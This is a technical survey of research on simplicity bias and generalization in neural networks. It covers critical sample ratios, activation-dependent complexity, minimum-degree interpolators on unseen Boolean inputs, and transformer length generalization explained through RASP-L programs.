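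Another test discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. Error was lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. Raising the limit further increased the error for σ = 8 but made little difference for σ = 1, because those networks rarely found more complex solutions.

These experiments connect complexity over the whole domain with in-distribution generalization. The test inputs are those left out of the training sample, so no part of the domain lies outside the support of the training distribution.

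### A thousand images in place of every input

Nobody can list an image classifier's outputs for every possible image, so both Oxford teams switch to the *critical sample ratio*, which Arpit and colleagues used in 2017. It is the share of data points that have, within a small box around them, an input the classifier puts in a different class. This estimates how often decision boundaries pass close to the data.

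Valle-Pérez and colleagues chose 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and sampled random parameters for a four-layer convolutional network. Sets of labels with a lower critical sample ratio were more likely to result, and the correlation was strong. Mingard and colleagues found that increasing σ from 1 to 2 made high ratios much more likely on 1,000 MNIST images. After training on 1,000 images, the more strongly biased networks made fewer errors on 1,000 others. Their advantage shrank when a quarter or half of the training labels were wrong, as it had for complex Boolean targets.

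These results resemble those for seven bits but support a narrower claim, partly because Mingard and colleagues define a function only by its labels on the training and test sets. For seven bits, these sets together make up the whole domain. For MNIST, they contain 2,000 images, so two networks that agree on those images count as the same function even if they disagree on every other input.

The critical sample ratio also measures something different from compressibility. If neighbours are inputs that differ by a single bit, the function that returns its last bit has a ratio of 1, because flipping that bit always changes the output. Parity has the same ratio, although its outputs are much harder to compress. Conversely, a network that gave random labels to 1,000 well-separated images and was flat around each one would have a ratio of zero, but the list of labels would be incompressible. Gamba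 and colleagues' widest networks, which were flat even around mislabelled images, came close to this.

For functions of seven-bit inputs, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that Lempel-Ziv complexity correlates with two measures of sensitivity, so in practice low complexity and low sensitivity often occur together. But the image experiments show only that the decision boundaries of random networks tend to lie away from natural images, and that a stronger tendency is associated with better accuracy on similar images. They provide no evidence about the rest of the pixel domain.

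### Changing the activation function

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured random networks with continuous inputs. For networks with two inputs, they calculated the output at each point of a 64 × 64 grid covering the square [−1, 1]², and scored the 4,096 outputs in three ways:

- **Frequency.** A Fourier transform breaks the outputs down into waves. The score is the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave. A wave of size 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of size 1 at frequency 5 give (3 × 1 + 1 × 5)/4 = 2.
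- **Polynomial order.** The method is almost the same, with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves.
- **Compressibility.** They rounded the outputs to ten levels and applied Lempel-Ziv compression. Reading the grid in a different order made very little difference.

The three scores correlated closely. Random ReLU networks scored low on all of them, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply as depth and weight size increased. Part of the reason is that ReLU(az) = a · ReLU(z) for any positive a, so multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by a positive constant only rescales its output. But tanh(az) becomes a steep step as a grows.

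Among other components, residual connections lowered complexity, while multiplying internal values together raised it. Layer normalization, which rescales the values in each layer to a fixed mean and variance, almost removed the effect of weight size. Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias is a property of particular designs, not of neural networks in general.

They also built a model with no preference for any frequency by training the sizes and shifts of a fixed set of sine waves. It fit its training points perfectly, but its predictions everywhere else looked random.

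A strong simplicity bias can also be harmful. In one task, networks had to decide whether the sum of several whole numbers, modulo M, was at most M/2. A smaller M makes the answer alternate more quickly as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training data perfectly and still failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once the researchers tuned a *prefactor*, a constant that multiplies the input to each activation function. The best prefactor was larger for smaller M.

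### Learning the colour or the digit

In Teney and colleagues' next experiment, the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Each input was a handwritten digit beside a column of uniformly grey pixels, whose brightness served as the "colour". The networks had to predict a number proportional to the digit. In training, the colour indicated the right answer in all but 3 per cent of the examples, so a network could do well by using the colour and ignoring the digit. This is called *shortcut learning*. To see what each network had learned, the researchers used one test set where only the digit predicted the answer and another where only the colour did.

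A grid is impossible with this many inputs, so the researchers chose random corners of the input domain, where every pixel has an extreme value, and joined them with straight lines. They measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of untrained networks' outputs along these lines. Almost all of the lines pass through images that look like static and nothing like a digit.

For tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, this complexity rose with the prefactor. Networks with small prefactors learned to rely on the colour. Accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate prefactor and fell at larger ones. So complexity far from the data, measured before training, predicted how trained networks behaved when the colour was no longer informative.

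This is one of the few results that link complexity away from the data to out-of-distribution behaviour, but it doesn't show that complexity there causes the behaviour. Changing the prefactor also changes the function near the digits, and Teney and colleagues did not measure complexity there. The experiment also used one dataset and small networks, and it does not show whether measures of simplicity bias predict accuracy under distribution shift on realistic image tasks.

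### How much training adds

All these arguments assume that the bias of random networks largely determines what training finds. A strong version of this idea, the *volume hypothesis*, is that most parameter settings that fit the training data also generalize well, so an optimizer needs no bias of its own to find a good one.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, tests this with small convolutional networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Even the smallest network has 75,958 weights, too many to check every setting, so the researchers use a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. They keep a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and make the walk less likely to move to combinations with high estimates. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show how common each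 one is.

The table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training examples with the accuracy of gradient descent, for the smallest network:

| Training examples | MNIST, random setting | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random setting | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
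| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the networks' own bias accounts for much of their accuracy. But gradient descent adds a lot. Its advantage shrank in most cases as the training set grew, but it had not disappeared at 600 examples. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed, since one that rejected the hypothesis used at most 32 examples and one that supported it used far more. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

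### Inputs that never occur

The whole-domain approach gives every input equal weight. This is harmless for seven-bit inputs, because every one of them can occur in training and testing. But nearly all possible pixel arrays look like random noise, so a bias that holds over all of them might not hold on the few that look like photographs.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko argue that simplicity bias, unlike generalization, is a well-defined property of the learning setup. They see an advantage in not having to specify which inputs will occur. Defining simplicity bias requires no labels or test distribution, because the architecture and the distribution of random parameters give every function a probability. But comparing functions still requires choosing a set of inputs, and this choice can change the result.

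Suppose the only natural inputs are the eight seven-bit strings that start with 0000, and a model sets its outputs on these eight by coin flips and returns 0 on the other 120. All its functions have low Lempel-Ziv complexity over the whole domain. For example, if the eight outputs match parity, the full string is 01101001 followed by 120 zeros, which has six words, while a random string of 128 digits typically has about 20. By this measure the model has a strong simplicity bias. But it has none on the natural inputs, where learning seven of the eight outputs would not help predict the last. Simplicity bias is therefore well defined without a test distribution, but to predict generalization we have to measure it on the inputs we care about.

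There are reasons to think that real networks are less extreme than the imaginary model, which is irregular exactly where the natural inputs are. An untrained network's parameters don't depend on the data, so it could match this pattern only by coincidence. Mingard and colleagues also proved in 2019 that adding ReLU layers to an infinitely wide network strengthens its bias towards low entropy for any distribution of inputs, including natural images. Their result covers only the balance between the two outputs, not how regular they are. The coincidence argument no longer applies after training, because training adjusts the function at the data. In Humayun and colleagues' networks, for example, linear regions first gathered around the training images and later moved to the decision boundary.

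Kolmogorov complexity also avoids part of the problem, because it is not an average over inputs. A short program that computes a network's output everywhere also produces its labels for any 1,000 images we supply. An arbitrary list of 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so a program much shorter than that guarantees regular labels on those images. In the imaginary model, eight bits are enough to specify a function, which is far fewer than 128 arbitrary outputs would need but no saving for only eight outputs. The measures researchers actually calculate don't provide this guarantee. An average frequency can be low because the function is smooth over static, and a Lempel-Ziv score from random lines through pixel space may not reflect the function's behavior near photographs.

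The Oxford researchers explain good generalization by a match between simple targets and networks that favour simple functions. Every Boolean target in their experiments has a correct output for all 128 inputs. In a task that separates cats from dogs, however, an image of static has no correct label, so the target's complexity is defined only on images that show one or the other. For such tasks, a match between network and target over the whole domain has no clear meaning, and the explanation has to rely on the network's bias on natural images.

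## Boolean functions learned with part of the domain missing

In the seven-bit experiments, any input could have appeared in training. Suppose instead that some inputs never can, although each has a correct output. A network may then fit every possible training example and still return any output on the missing inputs.

### Why outputs on the training support are not enough

Two functions that are both correct everywhere on a training support S have identical outputs there, so they have the same training loss, the same balance between the two answers and the same Lempel-Ziv complexity on S. As with seven-bit parity, no measure of the outputs on S can show which of the two functions a network has learned, or what the network does outside S.

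Measures that use a neighbourhood of each seen input can distinguish some of these functions. Suppose inputs have two bits, each −1 or 1, and x₁ is always 1 in training. The functions x₁x₂ and x₂ agree on every seen input, but their derivatives with respect to x₁ are x₂ and 0, respectively. The Jacobian norm at every seen input is therefore √2 for x₁x₂ and 1 for x₂.

But the Jacobian only describes very small steps, and the nearest missing input is a distance of 2 away. The function

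h(x) = x₂ − x₂(1 − x₁)²/2

has the same value and the same Jacobian as x₂ wherever x₁ = 1. At x₁ = −1 it equals −x₂, so it matches x₁x₂ on all four possible inputs. The Jacobian at the seen inputs is therefore the same for a function that ignores x₁ and for one that is right on the whole domain. A neighbourhood that reached x₁ = −1 would separate them, but a sensitivity score still only gives the amount by which the output changes, not whether the new output is correct.

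This argument doesn't apply to measures of the parameters, such as the size of the weights, because two networks can agree on S and have different weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses which model training produces when many models fit the data but disagree elsewhere. In linear regression with at least as many features as examples, for instance, stochastic gradient descent provably finds the interpolator with the smallest weights, although nobody designed it to. If a similar rule holds for neural networks, researchers might be able to predict their outputs on inputs that training never covers.

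### Degree over the whole domain

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) look for such a rule in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. Their inputs are lists of d bits, each −1 or 1. They withhold part of the domain, the *unseen domain*, and train a network on all the other inputs, or on a large sample of them, until it fits the training data. They then examine which interpolator the network has learned.

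They measure complexity with the *Fourier-Walsh expansion*, which writes any function of such bits as a sum of products of bits:

f(x) = Σ_T c_T · Π_{i∈T} x_i

The polynomial for f has one term for each set T of bits, including a constant term for the empty set. Squares never appear, because x_i² = 1. The coefficient c_T is the average of f(x) · Π_{i∈T} x_i over all 2^d inputs, seen and unseen. The degree of f is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient, so it measures complexity over the whole domain.

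Several interpolators often have the same degree, so Abbe and colleagues use the *degree profile*, which lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, from d down to 0. One function counts as simpler than another if its profile has the smaller value at the first entry where the two profiles differ. The *minimum-degree interpolator* is the interpolator with the lowest profile.

For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training and the target is x₁ + x₂. The function 2x₁ also fits the data and has degree 1, but its squared coefficients add up to 4, while those of x₁ + x₂ add up to 2, so x₁ + x₂ is the minimum-degree interpolator. The minimum-degree interpolator is always unique, because if two different interpolators had the same profile, their average would also fit the data and have a lower profile.

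The minimum degree depends on the structure of the training support. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) proves that if a few hidden variables generate all the observed bits, the minimum-degree solution of any task has degree at most the number of hidden variables, however many bits there are.

### A majority vote with one case missing

Abbe and colleagues illustrate the idea with three voters, where −1 is a vote against and 1 a vote in favour. The target is the majority:

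Maj(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

It has degree 3, and its profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). In the training data, voters 1 and 2 never both vote against, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is always 0. Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 on every seen input. The product x₁x₂x₃ can then be replaced by x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₃, which gives

m(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

This function has degree 2, and we can check it against the majority on all eight inputs.

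| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | In training? | Majority | m(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | No | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | No | −1 | −3 |

On the two unseen inputs, m(x) equals 2x₃ − 1, while the true majority is −1. If voters 1 and 2 vote against and voter 3 votes in favour, m returns 1, which is the wrong winner. If all three vote against, m returns −3, which has the right sign but three times the correct magnitude.

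To see why m is the minimum-degree interpolator, let a and b be the outputs at the two unseen inputs, with x₃ = 1 and x₃ = −1 respectively. Any choice of a and b gives an interpolator. The coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ is (a − b − 4)/8, so the interpolator has degree 2 if a − b = 4 and degree 3 otherwise. When a − b = 4, the coefficients of x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ are both −1/2, and the coefficient of x₁x₂ is (a + b + 2)/8, which is zero only if a + b = −2. The lowest profile therefore has a = 1 and b = −3.

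The same example shows how a neighbourhood measure can fail even when the neighbourhoods cover the whole domain. Both unseen inputs are one flip away from seen ones. For each flip of a bit, take half the change in the output and square it, so that a switch between −1 and 1 counts as 1. Adding this up over the three flips at each seen input gives the following:

| Seen input | Majority | m(x) |
|---|---|---|
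| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) | 2 each | 1 each |
| (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) | 2 each | 3 each |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Majority and m have the same average sensitivity at the seen inputs, although they disagree on both unseen ones.

### Why training can favour low degree

Abbe and colleagues prove that three simple kinds of model learn the minimum-degree interpolator, or come arbitrarily close to it. Their most general result is for the *random features model*,

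f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x + b_i),

which is a network with one hidden layer whose weights w_i and biases b_i keep their random starting values. Training only adjusts the output weights a_i. If these start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error finds the interpolator for which Σ a_i² is smallest.

High degrees are expensive for this model. The coefficient of a product of k bits in a typical random feature is small, with a square of order 1/d^k, so the model needs large output weights to build such a product. The cost of a function is therefore roughly its squared coefficients at each degree k, multiplied by d^k and added up. Ignoring constant factors, the costs of the two voting functions are

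majority: (3/4)d + (1/4)d³
m: (3/2)d + (1/2)d².

With d = 3, majority and m both have a penalty of 9. With 40 bits, of which 37 don't affect the vote, the penalty is about 16,000 for majority but only 860 for m. The irrelevant bits thus increase the penalty on high degrees, even though neither function uses those bits.

The theorem requires the number of features to go to infinity first and the number of bits second, while the target and the unseen domain depend on a fixed number P of bits. The activation function σ must also express products of up to P bits well enough. Polynomials such as (1 + z)^P meet this condition, but ReLU only partly does, because its features give unusually little weight to products of three, five or any larger odd number of bits. In one experiment, the target was x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆, and x₁ was always 1 in the training data. With ReLU, the model replaced x₁x₂x₃ with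 x₂x₃ but gave x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆ equal coefficients. With (1 + z)⁶, it learned the minimum-degree interpolator, x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆.

The other two theorems cover linear networks, which have no activation function, on linear targets with one bit frozen at 1. The frozen bit's term c·x_k then equals c throughout training, so the minimum-degree interpolator adds c to the constant term and does not depend on x_k. One theorem covers *diagonal* networks of two or more layers, in which each input has its own chain of weights. The other covers fully connected networks with two layers, and requires the second layer's starting weights to be large enough relative to the first's. In both cases, the coefficient of the frozen bit becomes negligible if the starting weights are small enough.

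This happens because the last layer's bias learns first. The weights start small, which makes all the other gradients small, but the bias's gradient doesn't depend on the size of the weights at the start of training. By the time the other weights have grown, the bias has already fit the constant, including the frozen bit's contribution. For example, if the target is 1 + 2x₁ and x₁ is frozen at 1 during training, the network learns the constant 3 and returns 3 instead of −1 at x₁ = −1.

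### Transformers on 15 and 40 bits

None of these proofs covers a transformer, so Abbe and colleagues tested a 12-layer *encoder-only* transformer, in which every token can use information from every other token. They trained it on all the seen inputs in three tasks with 15-bit inputs.

| Target | Missing inputs | Minimum-degree interpolator | Its output on the missing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁ | x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ | True value with the sign reversed |
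| x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −3 instead of 1 |
| Sum of 15 products of three neighbouring bits in a ring | x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | The same sum, with x₁x₂x₃ replaced by x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1 | 8 too high |

Averaged over ten runs, the transformer came very close to the minimum-degree interpolator in all three tasks, and the coefficients of the replaced terms were near zero. Its error on the third task was also close to the interpolator's. Abbe and colleagues report a generalization error of 8.14 ± 0.9 for the transformer. The interpolator's squared error is 64 on the missing eighth of the domain and zero elsewhere, which averages to exactly 8.

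They also embedded the three-bit majority function in 40-bit inputs and trained on 32,768 sampled inputs. The transformer learned m mixed with a small amount of the majority function. A network with four fully connected hidden layers and a very wide network with one hidden layer learned mixtures with more of the majority function. No model recovered the majority function itself, although that function treats its three input bits alike and m does not.

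*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) repeated some of these tests. A standard transformer was right on all seen inputs for both the product of two bits and the majority. On unseen inputs, its accuracy was 0 per cent for the product and 60 per cent for the majority, with a standard deviation of 22 points over five runs. If we judge outputs by their sign, the minimum-degree interpolator would score 0 per cent for the product and 50 per cent for the majority. The transformer's majority result is consistent with that 50 per cent, but it varied too much between runs to be strong support.

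Several changes to the set-up weaken the bias. Suppose the target is x_i x_j and x_i is always 1. Every interpolator that uses only these two bits and has no constant term is then a mixture

(1 − α)x_j + αx_i x_j,

where α is the *leakage*. The minimum-degree interpolator has α = 0 and the true function has α = 1. At x_i = −1 the mixture gives (1 − 2α)x_j, so with α = 0.5 its output is zero.

Abbe and colleagues measured leakage in transformers with *causal attention*, in which each token can only use information from itself and earlier tokens. With 16 bits and no explicit position information, α was 0.55 when the target was the product of the first two bits and the first bit was frozen. It was 0.47 when the target was the product of the last two bits and the last bit was frozen. In the other six arrangements it was at most 0.15. Adding position information lowered the 0.55 to 0.17 and the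 0.47 to 0.01.

The learned function also depended on the number of irrelevant bits. When the target was the product of four bits, one of them frozen, an encoder-only transformer almost recovered the true function if the input contained no other bits. As Abbe and colleagues added irrelevant bits, it soon learned the minimum-degree interpolator instead. The random features model showed a similar trend on the product of two bits, as we would expect from the formula.

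Knowledge of the target can also overcome the bias. On the task with the ring of bits, Abbe and colleagues penalised the network whenever its output changed after a random reordering of the input bits, which reduced the error from 8.14 to 0.95. Ma and colleagues added a learnable *attention mask* that initially favours attention between the positions relevant to the task. It raised accuracy on unseen inputs to 100 per cent for both the product and the majority. When they put the same pattern only into the starting weights that determine attention, training largely erased it, and accuracy stayed at 0 per cent for the product and 64 to 70 per cent for the majority. The mask shows that a transformer can extrapolate correctly on these tasks, but Ma and colleagues designed it by hand for each task, knowing the rule the network was meant to learn.

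### Twenty bits, five of them constant

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest counterexample. The target function is the AND of 20 bits, now written as 0 and 1, which is 1 if all the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Half the training examples are all ones, and the rest have a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits are always 1 in training. Half the test examples are also all ones, but the rest have a single 0 among the last five bits.

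The minimum-degree interpolator can't depend on a bit that is constant in training. With bits coded as −1 and 1, any product containing that bit could drop it without changing an output on the training inputs, and dropping it would lower the profile. So a network that followed the minimum-degree rule would ignore the last five bits, return 1 on every test input and be right on half of them. But Zhou and colleagues' two-layer transformer was right on 100 per cent of the test inputs.

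To see why the prediction fails, it helps to write the interpolator down. Only 16 different inputs occur in training, and

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₅ − 14

fits all of them, because it is 1 when there is no 0 and 0 when there is one. But

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19

fits them too, and it is also right on every test input. Both have degree 1. When we convert them to the coding with −1 and 1, every bit in the sum gets a coefficient of 1/2, so the squared coefficients at degree 1 add up to 3.75 for the first function and 5 for the second. The wrong prediction rests entirely on this difference. The profile charges for each extra bit, and a transformer may not.

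Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data in RASP-L, a small programming language designed so that each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A one-line program can compute the AND by searching all the earlier positions for a 0 and returning 1 if there is none. Limiting the search to the first 15 positions would make the program longer without improving its fit to the training data. They note that fully connected networks, which have no attention layer to run such a search, do not behave like this on the AND.

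The full AND is also simpler by some other measures over the whole domain, such as the Lempel-Ziv count. Its outputs for all 1,048,576 inputs, listed in the usual order, are a row of zeros and a final 1, which gives two words. The outputs of the AND of the first 15 bits end in 32 ones, which gives three words. By degree, however, the full AND is as complex as a function of 20 bits can be, because its expansion includes the product of all 20 bits.

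Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because every bit matters to the target. They expect the minimum-degree bias to return when there are enough irrelevant bits, as it did for the product of four bits. This is plausible, but they did not report testing it on the AND. Their experiments also differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, who used causal attention and 16 distinct training inputs. Abbe and colleagues used thousands of inputs and mostly worked with encoder-only transformers.

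The perfect score is not enough to identify which function the transformer learned. The test has only six different inputs, none with more than one 0. A network that computed the AND would pass, but so would one that computed x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 19. On an input with ten zeros, the first would output 0 and the second −9.

### Inputs with more than two values

The minimum-degree rule becomes less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer to multiply x₁ and x₂ when each of 15 inputs could be −1, 0 or 1. At least one of the two factors was always 1 in training, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 again fits every example and has the lowest possible degree. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the transformer instead converged to a function very close to

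½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. On the inputs missing from training, the three functions are:

| x₁ | x₂ | True product | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Degree-4 function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The last column is the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The same is true on the seen inputs, because if one factor is 1, the product equals the other factor, which is never larger than 1. So the transformer learned a function that looks complicated as a polynomial but takes only a few words to describe.

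A learning rate of 10⁻⁵ had led the transformer to the minimum-degree interpolator when the inputs were bits. Here, at the same rate, the transformer had not settled after six million steps, but its coefficient for x₁x₂ was too large for that interpolator. The bias remained in another task, where the target was the constant 1, inputs ranged from −2 to 2, and x₁ was always 1. The transformer learned the constant and ignored x₁.

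The random features model failed on that easier task. Pushkin and colleagues prove that with the activation (1 + z)², and with at least three possible values for each of the other inputs, it converges to

(2/5)x₁ + 3/5

as the number of features and then the number of inputs grow. This is 1 whenever x₁ = 1, but at x₁ = −1 it is 1/5. Experiments with 15 inputs came close to this result. With a sigmoid activation, the same model learned almost exactly the constant 1, so the extrapolation depended on the activation function as well as on the data.

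Pushkin and colleagues also found two ways to restore the minimum-degree rule for random features:

- **Very small random weights.** If the number of inputs stays fixed and the random weights and biases shrink towards zero, the model converges to an interpolator of the lowest possible degree, for real-valued inputs and any training region. The proof requires a polynomial activation function in which every coefficient is nonzero. Several interpolators can share the lowest degree, and in one experiment the model learned one that used x₁ unnecessarily.
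- **A different coding of the inputs.** If an input has n possible values, they can be represented by n evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. With this coding, the model learns an interpolator of minimum degree even with weights of the usual size. For n = 2 the points are 1 and −1, so the Boolean case is a special case of this one.

The second result means that whether a function has "low degree" depends partly on how we encode the inputs. Relabeling an input's values can change which function the model learns.

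### The simplest interpolator depends on the measure

Even for a small problem in the standard Boolean coding, different measures over the whole domain can select different functions. For the majority vote with two missing inputs, minimizing three measures over all real-valued interpolators gives these outputs:

| Measure minimized over all eight inputs | Output at (−1, −1, 1) | Output at (−1, −1, −1) |
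|---|---|---|
| Degree profile | 1 | −3 |
| Average squared output | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared change when one bit flips | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| True majority, for comparison | −1 | −1 |

Each measure corresponds to a possible learner. The first row shows what random features learn when there are many irrelevant bits. The second row shows what they would learn if they expressed products of every degree equally well, because the penalty on a function would then be the unweighted sum of its squared coefficients, which equals its average squared output.

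A whole-domain complexity score can therefore predict extrapolation only if the learner keeps that score low. Experiments have to establish which score the learner keeps low for a given architecture, input coding and number of irrelevant bits. The degree profile was such a score for encoder-only transformers on bits with many irrelevant inputs, but not on the AND or on three-valued multiplication. Accuracy on the seen inputs was perfect in all these cases, so it did not distinguish them.

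Even if we could predict a learner's outputs on the missing inputs, those outputs might not be correct. None of the three measures selects the majority rule, so a learner that minimized any of them would return wrong outputs on those inputs.

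## Sequence models tested beyond their training lengths

The Boolean tasks above had a fixed number of input bits, but language models accept sequences of many lengths, and training can cover only the shorter ones. If the training data contain every sequence of up to N symbols, the training support is finite and the rest of the input domain is infinite. Researchers call accuracy on the longer sequences *length generalization*.

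A function on an infinite domain has no complete list of outputs to compress. Researchers therefore usually measure the complexity of the program that computes the outputs, since one short program can handle sequences of every length.

### The shortest rule for short inputs

The shortest program that fits all inputs up to length N can differ from the shortest program that is correct at every length. A task from *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate this. The input is a string of a's and b's, and the answer is yes if the string contains more than k a's and more a's than b's.

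Let k = 2. A string of at most five symbols with at least three a's has at most two b's, so the second condition is redundant. The shortest rule that fits these strings is "more than two a's". This rule fails on some strings of length 6, such as aaabbb, and on about 54 per cent of all strings of length 100.

Training on strings up to length 6 rules out this shortcut but not every other one. For example, the single comparison 3A − B > 6, where A and B are the numbers of a's and b's, is right on every string up to length 7 but fails on some strings of length 8, such as aaaabbbb.

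### RASP-L and its predictions

Zhou and colleagues, whose transformer learned the AND of 20 bits, created RASP-L to predict length generalization. It is a restricted form of RASP, a 2021 language for describing what transformers can compute. A program turns a sequence into another of the same length, and its last entry is the predicted next token. There are no loops or branches, only two kinds of operation:

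- **Operations on single positions**, such as adding 1 to every number.
- **Attention steps.** Each position is compared with itself and all earlier ones. The step selects the positions that pass a test and returns the mean, minimum or maximum of the values there.

Two restrictions are meant to keep programs learnable. Numbers must be small integers, and a program can compare positions or move one step forwards or backwards, but can't do other arithmetic on them. For example, halving a position to find the middle of the input would require position codes that still work at lengths the network wasn't trained on.

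Counting is one task that a short program can solve. Given "2 5 >", the network should continue with 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. The program finds the two numbers in the prompt and writes the first. It then keeps adding 1 to the last number written and writing the result, until it reaches the second. None of these steps depends on the length of the count.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if it fits its training data well and three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must exist for the task, and the training data must be diverse enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on other inputs. The task with a's and b's does not meet the third condition if training stops at length 5.

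They tested the conjecture on seven tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Longest training sequences | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | 50 | Near perfect at length 100 |
| Most frequent of 52 symbols | Yes | 10 | Median of 50% at length 60 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | Yes | 40 | Perfect at length 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | 35 | High at length 50 |
| Copying strings of two symbols | No | Various | Failed to generalize |
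| Addition | No | Various | At chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | No | Various | At chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

Diversity mattered too. When all the training sequences for counting had the same length, the network did not generalize at all.

Seven tasks is a small sample, and "no short program" partly means that the researchers could not write one. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which they changed a task's format to make its program shorter or longer.

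For addition, the researchers labelled the digits so that a program could match them without arithmetic on positions. They tested 50-digit sums in which a carry runs through the whole number. When the network wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, each carry depended only on the step before, and most runs were perfect once the training sums had more than 40 digits. The usual order needs a much longer program, and no run generalized with it at first. That order worked after they balanced the training data so that long carries were common, as the third condition suggests.

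For parity, the network wrote down the running parity after each 1. Every run trained on lengths up to 40 was perfectly accurate at length 50. But in the task of finding the most frequent symbol, writing intermediate steps that look natural to a person but require a longer program lowered accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the conjecture. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, so they can't say in advance how diverse the data must be. They also can't predict how far beyond the training lengths a network will generalize.

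### Coordinates that stay constant in training

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, treat an input's length as the number of dimensions in which it can vary. They represent every input by N values of −1 or 1. In a short input, only the first N₀ values vary, and the rest are 1. Models are trained only on short inputs and then tested on all inputs.

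As with the frozen bits above, the minimum-degree interpolator does not depend on the constant coordinates, so it fails on every target that depends on any of them. Most tasks of interest on long inputs depend on the later symbols.

Their example is the target 4x₁ + 3x₂, where x₂ = 1 throughout training. The minimum-degree interpolator is 4x₁ + 3, which is wrong whenever x₂ = −1. Suppose, however, that we know in advance that the target depends on the input only through the combination

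u = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂.

A model restricted to the form c₀ + c₁u must satisfy c₀ + 1.4c₁ = 7 and c₀ − 0.2c₁ = −1. The only solution is 5u, which equals 4x₁ + 3x₂ and is right everywhere. Chen and colleagues also give the model a second combination, 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, and claim that it still finds the target. But the assumption helps only if it excludes the wrong rule, 4x₁ + 3, and a model with both combinations can represent that rule. In terms of the two combinations, the squared coefficients at degree 1 add up to 16 for the wrong rule and 25 for the target, so the wrong rule again has the lower profile.

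Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues prove that any two rules that fit the training data have the same error on the larger domain, averaged over all targets consistent with those data. They state this result for every loss function, but it holds only for those that treat all wrong answers alike, such as the error rate. For example, with squared error and possible answers 0, 1 and 2, always answering 1 on new inputs gives a lower average error than always answering 0.

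For sequences, the most useful assumption is that the same operation applies at every position. Chen and colleagues study a simplified attention layer with a weight for each pair of positions. If each position has its own code, the weights between positions beyond N₀ stay at zero because training never changes them. If a weight depends only on the distance between two positions, short inputs also determine the weights at later positions. For targets it can represent, this layer generalizes to longer inputs if and only if the target uses only distances that occur in the short inputs. After training on ten positions, for example, it can extend a rule that compares neighbours but not one that compares symbols 12 places apart.

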